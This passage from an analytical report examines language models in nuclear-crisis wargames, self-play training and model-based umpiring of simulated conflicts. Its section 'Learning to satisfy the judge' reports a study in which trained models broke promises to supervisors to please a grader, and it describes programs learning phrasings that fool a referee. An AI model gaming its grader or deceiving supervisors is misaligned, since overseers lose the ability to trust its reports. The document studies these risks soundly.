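The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and more careful in others. All three were more likely to order the fleet to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, and in the second move all three favoured a surge in arms production. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though these were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

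Each model also wrote the whole discussion among a team of six imaginary advisers. The advisers hardly argued, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Making the advisers pacifists or aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect on the decisions.

In these simulations, a new character description did not produce a new kind of opponent. This is a problem for anyone who wants to generate practice games, because the Overcooked experiments showed that agents cope better with unfamiliar partners after training with varied ones. Newer models may be better at playing a role.

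*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were much like people's in the first rounds, then diverged. The models' explanations stressed stability and coordination and included little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London observed almost the opposite in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against its own copy, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. All three developers have since released newer models, which may play differently.

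On each turn, a model first assessed itself and its opponent and predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intended move (its *signal*) and chose its real move (its *action*), which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered them from −95 to 1,000 for his analysis, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

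Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns. Whether a scenario had a deadline greatly affected who won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

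GPT-5.2 usually held back while losing ground in games without a deadline, but escalated sharply in games with one. Its median highest action per game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. In one game, the players competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

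GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models and won six, all of them among the eight games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, this would have happened about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The deadline may not be the whole cause, though, because the deadline scenarios also had different stories, and in two of them the player's country or government faced destruction. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

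In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne's count includes two more severe actions that he described to the models as threats and preparations, so the number of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon may be slightly lower. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated to full nuclear war.

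Using these weapons, or threatening cities with them, seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after four of 28 actions at the tactical level or above.

No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Training data from these games would therefore contain no concessions, much as KataGo's self-play contained few attacks on rings of stones.

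The three games between copies of the same model also suggest that what a model learns from self-play would depend heavily on the starting model, though one game per model is very little evidence. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Gemini's lasted nine turns, and GPT-5.2's ran for all 40 without a decisive victory.

### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to concede. After each turn, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. For example, if one side sent a diplomatic protest and the other fired artillery, the side that fired gained territory. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for deaths.

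A wargame's designer decides what counts as winning, and Payne made his game zero-sum. In a real nuclear crisis, however, both sides can lose almost everything, and both may prefer compromise to war.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told the models that an enemy strike was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, a player that backed down would lose its allies.

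Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting caused the models' behaviour. He replies that the models behaved very differently from one another in the same setting and kept their styles when they switched sides. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not rule out that the rules and wording pushed all of them towards escalation, some further than others.

### The model, the prompt or the game

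League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. They published *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* in War on the Rocks, a defence and security outlet, in September. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words.

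In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: the players had no set goals and no menu of moves. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

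Rivera and colleagues had already run a related test in which they removed the nations' goals. GPT-3.5 then took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, which fits League and Dawson's suggestion, but its average escalation score did not change significantly. Neither measure changed significantly for GPT-4 or Claude 2.0. Goals may therefore matter most for rare, extreme moves, and only in some models.

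Small changes to the instructions can have a large effect too. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They asked it to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. This cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.4 to 2.8. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent on its own. What looks like an aggressive disposition may therefore result partly from the prompt and settings.

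Wording can also make models escalate more. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models played a game about sovereignty over Greenland. Framing the situation around coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, with increases in all eight models.

### A nuclear-policy benchmark without a game

A multiple-choice test can be run without an opponent or a score. The data company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built one that covers four areas of nuclear policy: how far a state should escalate a crisis, whether it should cooperate on arms control, how strongly it should oppose another state's nuclear programme, and whether it should seek nuclear weapons itself.

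*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 situations written by experts. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences. They asked each of eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures models' tendencies rather than their skill. Jensen and colleagues have not yet given the questions to people. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the results in December, Scale AI warns against reading the results as a ranking of models for nuclear decision support and adds that the benchmark cannot determine why the models differ.

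On the escalation questions, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, reached Payne's tactical level in 12 of 14 games.

Some of this gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the two players some 31 decisions between them. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of being nuclear, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be

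$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

Reaching 95 per cent would take a chance of about 9 per cent per decision. The number of opportunities explains a good part of the difference. But the models also seem to have been more likely to use nuclear weapons at each decision in Payne's game, where an opponent could answer each move with a harsher one and the more severe action gained territory.

The models were often inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. One game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would play the next, which is another reason for caution about Payne's 21 games.

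How often the models chose a nuclear option depended more on the country they advised than on added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. They chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect real doctrine, since states differ in how early they threaten to use nuclear weapons. The added sentences significantly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

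A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not predict its answers to other kinds of questions. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but declined to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. The fixed options may explain some of those refusals. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

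### Strategic reasoning or familiar texts

Payne believes his transcripts show real strategic ability. The models tried to deceive each other, reasoned about what their opponents believed and assessed their own weaknesses. His best example of deception is Claude's signalling. Claude's mild actions matched what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but when it acted in the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, it went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Claude also predicted its opponents' actions to within 50 points 66 per cent of the time.

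Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Payne required the models to judge their opponent's honesty and predict its moves on every turn, so the transcripts are naturally full of such reasoning. He also does not compare the predictions with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action. That rule might do quite well because players often stay at the same level for several turns.

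Payne is also unclear about when opponents see a signal. He writes in one passage that they must decide whether to trust it before they see the action, and in another that they see the signal only on the following turn. If the second account is right, a false signal could affect a player's reputation but could not mislead anyone about the move it described.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, explain escalation differently, arguing that models repeat the texts they were trained on. Published writing on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats, resolve and deterrence, and far less of it deals with ending a nuclear war early or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Rivera and colleagues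 had suggested something similar about academic writing but had not tested it.

There is some evidence that language models do not choose moves in wargames purely by working out which is best. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a fixed scenario in which only the language changes. Launching is always the best move under the rules, so a player that chose on that basis alone would launch whatever the language. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

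But the literature alone does not fully explain how the models played. Payne's three models were presumably trained on many of the same strategists, yet they played very differently. None of them offered a concession, although the Cuban missile crisis, one of the best-known events of the period he drew on, ended with concessions from both sides. GPT-5.2's late escalation also fits the rules of the game, since restraint keeps a player's options open while turns remain but only confirms a defeat on the last turn.

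Both explanations can be partly true. A model may well have learned how to reason about credibility from Cold War strategists and then applied that reasoning sensibly. For training, it matters most whether the model's choices still depend on the situation when it no longer resembles the texts the model learned from.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario, varying only whether the game sets the goals and whether the players choose from a menu. They estimate this would take a few hundred games. With 50 games for each of the four combinations, researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting whether either change shifts the rate of nuclear use by 20 percentage points.

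Changing the payoffs would test the models' reasoning more directly. Researchers could keep Payne's story unchanged but tell the players that matching concessions earn points for both sides. A model that reasons about the game should start making concessions, while one that repeats familiar arguments about resolve should keep escalating. The reverse test would keep the rules and change the story, for instance to two companies competing for radio frequencies. If the models stopped escalating without the nuclear vocabulary, their training texts would be the more likely source of the escalation.

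Deadlines need a similar test that runs the same scenario with and without a deadline. If GPT-5.2 escalated near the end only when it had a deadline, the scenario's story could not explain the escalation.

To test for deception, researchers could run half of the games with signals shown to the opponent before it moves, and tell the models in the other half that nobody will see their signals. A model has a reason to mislead only when it expects its opponent to see its signals. If the gap between signals and actions were equally large in both sets of games, it would be better explained by the model changing its plans after signaling or describing them poorly.

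Reasoning about an opponent's beliefs is harder to isolate, but researchers could replace the opponent halfway through a game with one that plays differently, without telling the model. The model's predictions should adjust within a few turns if they are based on the opponent's conduct, but stay roughly the same if they are based on the description of an "unpredictable" foreign leader that Payne gave to one side.

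## Who sets the rules and payoffs in a simulated conflict

Anyone who builds a crisis simulation has to decide what each move causes and which side did better. Self-play depends on these decisions because a program learns from the results of its games. The rules of Go determine both, but in a simulated war they come from an *adjudicator*, which may be a designer's formula, a human umpire or a language model.

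### Formulas, umpires and language models

Wargamers have argued about adjudication for two centuries. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the argument to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian wargame. In the 1820s, its umpires used tables and dice to work out what a cannon did to a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Wargamers now call the first method *rigid* and the second *free*. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules produce a result that the umpire may change.

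*Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* (Matlin, Mahajan et al., 2025) sorts games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator each have.

| | Adjudicator follows fixed rules | Adjudicator uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from set moves** | Chess, Go, Stratego, StarCraft | Free Kriegsspiel |
| **Players can propose anything** | Diplomacy with negotiation | Matrix games, Dungeons & Dragons |

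A *matrix game*, in which players propose actions in their own words and argue why those actions should work, is the closest of these to an open-ended conflict. The best-known successes of self-play are all in the left-hand column. Diplomacy belongs there because the players' conversations don't affect how their orders resolve.

Human umpires are too slow for most self-play. Each game in Epstein's study had 42 player actions. At one minute per ruling, umpiring 44 million such games, the number AlphaZero played to learn chess, would take about 3,500 years of continuous work. A pretrained model needs fewer games. GPT-3.5 played at most 5,000 when it was trained on dividing books, hats and balls. Umpiring 5,000 games of the length in Epstein's study would take 3,500 hours at the same pace, which a small staff could manage. For larger numbers of games, a developer needs a formula or a language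 model to make the rulings. Some seminars at the US Army War College already used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, according to War Room (2026), the college's online journal.

### The game of chicken

A formula is fast and consistent, but somebody has to choose its numbers. The game of chicken shows how much depends on them. Two states in a crisis each choose whether to yield or stand firm, and the table lists the payoffs for the state choosing the row.

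| | Other side yields | Other side stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0 | −1 |
| **Stand firm** | +1 | −*c* |

The number *c* is the cost of a clash, and it is greater than 1. If the other side stands firm with probability *p*, yielding earns −*p* on average and standing firm earns (1 − *p*) − *cp*. The two are equal when

$$(1-p) - cp = -p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{c}$$

At this equilibrium, if *c* is 2, each side stands firm half the time, and both stand firm in a quarter of crises. If *c* is 10, each side stands firm 10 per cent of the time, and both stand firm in 1 per cent of crises.

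Self-play can find this probability for any *c*. When copies of a program stand firm with probability above 1/*c*, yielding scores higher, so training makes them yield more. The reverse happens when the probability is below 1/*c*. This assumes that the program cannot tell which side it is playing. If it can, it may learn a convention in which one side always yields. Self-play cannot show whether *c* is right, however many games are run, because the simulator subtracts whatever number the designer entered.

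Training with the wrong value of *c* can lead to much larger losses. When two copies of a program meet, their gains and losses of 1 cancel out on average, which leaves each with an average payoff of −*cp*². Programs trained with *c* = 2 would each lose an average of 0.5 per crisis if that value were correct. If the real loss from a clash is 10, they each lose 2.5 on average, 25 times as much as they would with the right policy.

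A clash may also hurt one side more than the other. At the mixed equilibrium, each side's policy keeps the other indifferent, so it depends on the other side's *c*, which measures how much a clash would hurt that side. A designer would therefore need to know how much a foreign government thinks a war would hurt it, which is among the things governments most often misjudge.

Some of the harm from conflict is hard to express as a number. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) recounts John Emery's 2021 finding that computer-assisted wargames can lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Emery's explanation is that abstract games hide the ethical and other non-material harms of conflict. In the chicken game, leaving out those harms means setting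 *c* too low, so even players who reason well will stand firm too often.

Designers can also set payoffs without writing any numbers. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models compete in a strategy game whose instructions open by naming two ways to win, nuclear and military, and mention peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this wording plausibly contributed to the lopsided mix of outcomes. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons, and using them eliminates the opponent and ends the game. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of language, but a program trained on the game would learn that a nuclear attack carries no penalty for the attacker.

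### A language model as umpire

A language model can rule on moves that no formula covers. Epstein tested how consistent such rulings are by replaying 378 player actions from nine scripted games about a cyberattack by AI agents. For each action, the player claims a chance of success, the adjudicator sets a target, and a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the adjudicator.

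In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein also had two models rule on the same actions again. The table shows how often the second ruling changed the outcome.

| Model | Adjusting the rulebook's target | Setting its own target |
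|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Under the rulebook, 271 actions succeeded, compared with 251 when Gemini ruled freely. Gemini reversed 44 outcomes, but the total fell by only 20 because some reversals offset others. A designer who checked only how often players succeeded would have missed more than half of the reversals.

Random inconsistency is a fairly minor problem for training. Suppose that one ruling decides each game, that errors are equally likely in both directions, and that a second ruling changes a share *d* of the outcomes. The number of games needed to tell a better policy from a worse one then rises by a factor of about

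$$\frac{1}{1-2d}$$

When Opus rules freely, about 50% more games would make up for the noise in its rulings. A consistent bias is more serious, because the program would only learn it more thoroughly from more games. Epstein measured how much rulings vary but not whether they are right, because no answer key exists.

### How an assumption becomes a fact

Suppose that an umpire model tends to rule that naval blockades lead governments to negotiate. A player orders a blockade, and the umpire rules that the enemy has asked for talks. On the next turn, both players plan around those talks. The umpire's later rulings stay consistent with the first one, which is now in the game record. After 10,000 games, the data may show that blockades lead to talks 80 per cent of the time, with a margin of error below one percentage point. That figure precisely measures the umpire's tendency, though it could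 be mistaken for a finding about war.

Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar whom Epstein cites, calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. He recommends analysing adjudicators' behaviour the same way as players'. People can argue with a human umpire about whether a carrier would survive a missile attack, but an essay in War on the Rocks warns that they often accept a model's ruling without question. A program in self-play cannot dispute a ruling as unrealistic, because it has no other source of information about what would have happened.

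Matlin and colleagues list six problems with using language models in wargames. The hypothetical examples below show how each could affect an umpire.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Tendency to escalate | The umpire treats an ambiguous troop movement as an attack |
| Stated reasons that are not the real ones | It blames bad weather for a failed landing that it would also have failed in calm seas |
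| Hidden bias | It lets democracies withstand bombing better than dictatorships, though no rule says so |
| Losing track of a long game | Tanks cross a bridge on turn 12 that was destroyed on turn 2 |
| Sensitivity to instructions | A plan succeeds when the prompt asks for a "helpful assistant" and fails when it asks for a "skeptical critic" |
| Flattery | It approves the staff's favourite plan in an exercise meant to find the plan's flaws |

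Ordinary software can keep track of the bridge, and a fixed prompt at least makes the rulings comparable. Hidden bias is harder to fix, because detecting it requires comparing the model's rulings with something outside the model. Unreliable explanations make bias even harder to detect, since a reviewer may find nothing wrong with the umpire's stated reasons.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

Training on judged games rewards whatever the judge counts as success. A program could earn that reward with a plan that would work in reality or with one that the judge wrongly scores as a success. If the judge makes the same mistake every time, its scores will not distinguish between the two.

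In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes models follow their grader over the people they are meant to serve when the two conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the automated grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

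| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward, even when this went against the wishes of the company's leadership. It was not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it expected the grader to reward honesty.

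Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that optimizes for its grader's approval and a model that optimizes for doing the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so training gives developers no way to separate them. In programming, developers can construct cases where they know the grader is wrong, but in a simulated war they often do not know what the right ruling was. A real conflict has no grader, so a model that had learned to optimize for approval would have nothing to guide its choices.

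These tests involved code and promises, not wargames, but players in judged games have an obvious way to influence the judge through their wording. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tests models as referees in a horror role-playing game and finds that phrasings players naturally use to describe their actions can lead the models to misapply the rules. Calling a landing "well prepared" would not get troops ashore in a real crisis, but a program that played thousands of games before such a referee could discover which phrasings work best, much as the hide-and-seek agents discovered that they could ride on boxes.

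### What wargames can establish

Professional wargamers have long been cautious about treating a game's result as a prediction. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can reveal possible causes and effects, but how far they apply to a real war is a matter of judgement. Robert Rubel, then head of wargaming at the US Naval War College, bases this on a scale of uncertainty from John Hanley:

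- With no uncertainty, engineers can calculate the answer.
- Under *statistical* uncertainty, the starting conditions are unknown but their probabilities are known, as when a navy searches for a submarine.
- Under *stochastic* uncertainty, known probabilities determine the results of actions, as with dice.
- Under *strategic* uncertainty, the outcome depends on the independent choices of several players.
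- Under *structural* uncertainty, people understand so little about important parts of the problem that they cannot describe it in any of the other ways.

Self-play has handled the first four kinds of uncertainty successfully. Poker's rules, for example, specify exactly how the cards are dealt and which choices an opponent can make. War also involves structural uncertainty, so a designer has to replace the unknown parts of the conflict with assumptions before self-play can begin.

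Games can still establish some things firmly. Rubel describes a homeland security exercise in which a state agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster rather than wait for it to arrive. Another game showed that none of the US armed services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. The rules on federal aid and the shortage of equipment existed outside the games, so neither discovery depended on a game predicting the future.

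A game can also produce what Rubel calls "valid-looking garbage". If an umpire reads the wrong table of weapon effects, every later decision is based on the error. Rubel warns against excusing such mistakes as the "fog of war", since a real commander's confusion has causes that the game may not include. Still, he recommends leaving out whatever is not clearly related to a game's purpose, because too much detail can hide the relationship the game was designed to study.

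Rubel adopts Peter Perla's definition of a wargame as a model of war without real forces, in which the players' decisions affect events and events affect their decisions. He also requires the players to be human. League and Dawson reject that condition because they expect people and AI systems to make strategic decisions together. But they agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight.

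In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026), Margo Cohen doubts that language models will ever conduct a matrix game as a professional does. She argues that people bring grudges, friendships and patchy memories to a game, which make it more like a real conflict. In her view, a model pursues the goal it is given, while people treat survival as the real victory and weigh their own interests against a general need for stability. She also doubts that a model that will break rules to finish a task would keep a secret when a game required it.

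Cohen's article offers arguments rather than experiments, and "ever" is a strong claim. Matlin and colleagues expect language models to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, but a model could do that and still be a poor stand-in for a resentful minister. Cohen also makes a point more relevant to self-play, which is that the good designers she has met study the process of a game and may regard its ending as less meaningful. Ordinary self-play uses the ending to judge every decision that led to it.

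### Varying the payoffs

Developers could train a program under many different rules and payoffs. This would clearly help if the program knew the payoffs in each game. In chicken, it could learn the general rule 1/*c* and apply it to a new value of *c*. But someone would still have to provide *c* in a real crisis.

If the program does not know *c*, its policy depends on the range the designer chose. If *c* is equally likely to be 2 or 10, the average is 6, so the program learns to stand firm one time in six. If *c* is really 10, two copies lose about 0.28 each, far less than the 2.5 they would lose after training only on *c* = 2. But if *c* is really 1,000, they lose about 28 each, compared with 0.001 at the correct equilibrium. Training on varied values protects against errors within the range the designer considered, but not against a value far outside it.

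The starting situation needs to vary as well. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* gives the example of a crisis game that begins with China mobilised and committed to war and American forces out of position. China then always wins. A developer could generate thousands of versions of this game with different weather, ships and dates without testing the assumption that determines the result.

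Variation may be most useful for identifying which assumptions matter. If a policy works for every *c* from 2 to 100, a developer can worry less about the exact number, but without better evidence, a strategist should not rely on a policy that changes sharply between 2 and 3. Variation may not stop a program from learning to please its judge, as Højmark and colleagues warn, because that habit can earn rewards in every game.

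### Using several judges

A panel of judges reduces the influence of any one model's peculiarities. Epstein tested a panel of models from four developers and took the median of their rulings. Removing one member changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, whereas replacing one model with another as the sole judge changed 7.9 per cent, even when both started from the rulebook. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the other members do not rule again when one is removed, so the first figure excludes any inconsistency between a model's repeated rulings.

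Shared errors remain. If each judge's error has variance *σ*² and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* judges is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging four of them reduces the variance by 37.5 per cent, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than half. Models trained on many of the same books about war are likely to share some assumptions. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Different models may have different biases, but those biases could all skew the results in the same direction.

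In Epstein's test, the amount of disagreement between the judges' ratings did not indicate which rulings were fragile. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raises a related concern about using language models in place of experts, since the models providing the estimates have the same architectures as those being assessed. It calls this problem "epistemic circularity" and recommends combining the models with human experts. Even in a large training run, human umpires could review a random sample of rulings, which would make it harder for a program to profit from mistakes that people can recognise, but they would miss the mistakes that experts share with the models.

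### Calibrating against past crises

A developer could check an adjudicator against evidence from outside the models by giving it the situation at some point in a past crisis, asking what would happen next, and comparing its answers with the historical record. However, a model that correctly predicts that Soviet ships will turn back in October 1962 may only be reproducing its training data. League and Dawson propose changing historical scenarios gradually to find where models stop reproducing memorized events and start reasoning, but once a scenario differs from history, there is no record to check the answers against.

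The historical record also has the least evidence about the outcomes whose payoffs matter most. Suppose all states play chicken at the equilibrium for *c* = 10. They clash in 1 per cent of crises, so the chance that a hundred crises contain no clash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A researcher could easily have a hundred cases and no direct evidence of the payoff from a clash. There are no cases of nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

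The researcher could instead estimate *c* from how often states stand firm. In a hundred crises, the two sides make 200 decisions, of which about 20 would be to stand firm. Allowing one standard error either way, *c* is roughly 8 to 13. This estimate is useful, but it holds only if every crisis has the same payoffs and every government plays the equilibrium. It also measures only how much leaders believed they would lose in a war, and they may have been wrong.

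Calibration works better for the physical parts of a war, because armies can repeatedly measure how far a missile flies, how much fuel a tank uses and how long a port takes to unload a ship. A program could therefore practise moving supplies under fire in a fairly trustworthy simulator, even if nobody could build one that reliably predicted whether the enemy's government would surrender.

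## Framing a conflict and solving a game

*Framing* a conflict means deciding who the players are, what they can do and what counts as success. Making these choices for a simulated crisis settles part of the strategy before anyone makes a move. Sceptics of self-play argue that framing is the decisive part of strategy in an open-ended conflict, and that self-play can begin only after someone has done it.

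The claim about timing follows from what self-play is. Formally, a game is

$$G = (N, A, u)$$

where *N* is the set of players, *A* the actions open to them and *u* their payoffs. Self-play takes *G* as given and searches for a good policy. AlphaZero's training changed its network's parameters, but it could not have added a piece to the board or brought in a third player.

Whether framing is also *decisive* is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by situation. A general who has to hold a particular bridge until morning already has most of the frame, while a president who has just learned that a rival is building missile bases nearby has to work out much more of it.

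### Focal points

The sceptics' view comes partly from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people to coordinate without communicating. In one puzzle, two people had to meet in New York without having agreed on a place or time. Most respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The sample was small and informal, and came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why they chose a railway station. Such a choice is a *focal point*, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the other to pick it.

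Two of Schelling's other puzzles show that payoffs alone do not determine the focal point. In the first, two people each claim part of $100. They get what they claimed if the claims total $100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

In the second puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 owe a joint tax of $25. Each writes down an amount to pay, and if the amounts total less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. This is the first puzzle on a smaller scale, because it is equivalent to two people who have each paid $25 claiming shares of a $25 refund. Of 16 people, 12 divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 and $15, rather than evenly at $12.50 each. Mentioning the incomes changed the answer even though they had no effect on the payoffs.

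A program given only the players, actions and payoffs could distinguish these puzzles only by the size of the sums. Schelling concludes that pure analysis cannot produce the principles of good play in a mixed-motive game, any more than it can prove that a joke is funny. He adds that "poets may do better than logicians" at finding focal points. He exempts zero-sum games, where a player gains nothing by being understood, and the record of self-play in Go and poker supports that exemption.

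Focal points support only part of the sceptics' case, because the players in these puzzles already know their options and what they want. The formal description leaves out how people will interpret the situation. Human data can supply some of that, as it did for Diplomacy programs, and a language model's training data presumably includes plenty of text about Grand Central. Schelling's argument therefore counts against learning from payoffs alone much more than against AI in general.

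### Small worlds and missing options

The statistician Leonard Savage, who published an influential theory of rational choice in 1954, compared the proverb "Look before you leap", which recommends planning for every contingency, with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", which recommends waiting. His theory formalised the first, and he restricted it to what he called *small worlds*, where a person can think through all the possibilities beforehand. Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes his remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play chess by the first proverb.

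The picnic and the chess game pose quite different problems for self-play. Chess has too many positions to examine completely, but its rules generate all of them, so a program can sample the important ones and learn from them. Faster computers help with chess because the difficulty is the number of positions. No rules generate everything that could happen at a picnic. Rain and wasps are easy to list, but few people would think to include a film crew that has closed the road.

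In 1977 Peter Bennett proposed a way to describe conflicts in which the players have different lists. He called it a *hypergame*. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define it as a collection of perceived games, one for each player *i*:

$$H = (N, \{G_i\}_{i \in N}), \qquad G_i = (N_i, A_i, R_i)$$

Here *N*ᵢ is the set of players that *i* thinks are involved, *A*ᵢ the actions that *i* thinks they have, and *R*ᵢ how *i* thinks each player ranks the outcomes. Rankings replace numerical payoffs because real outcomes are hard to quantify.

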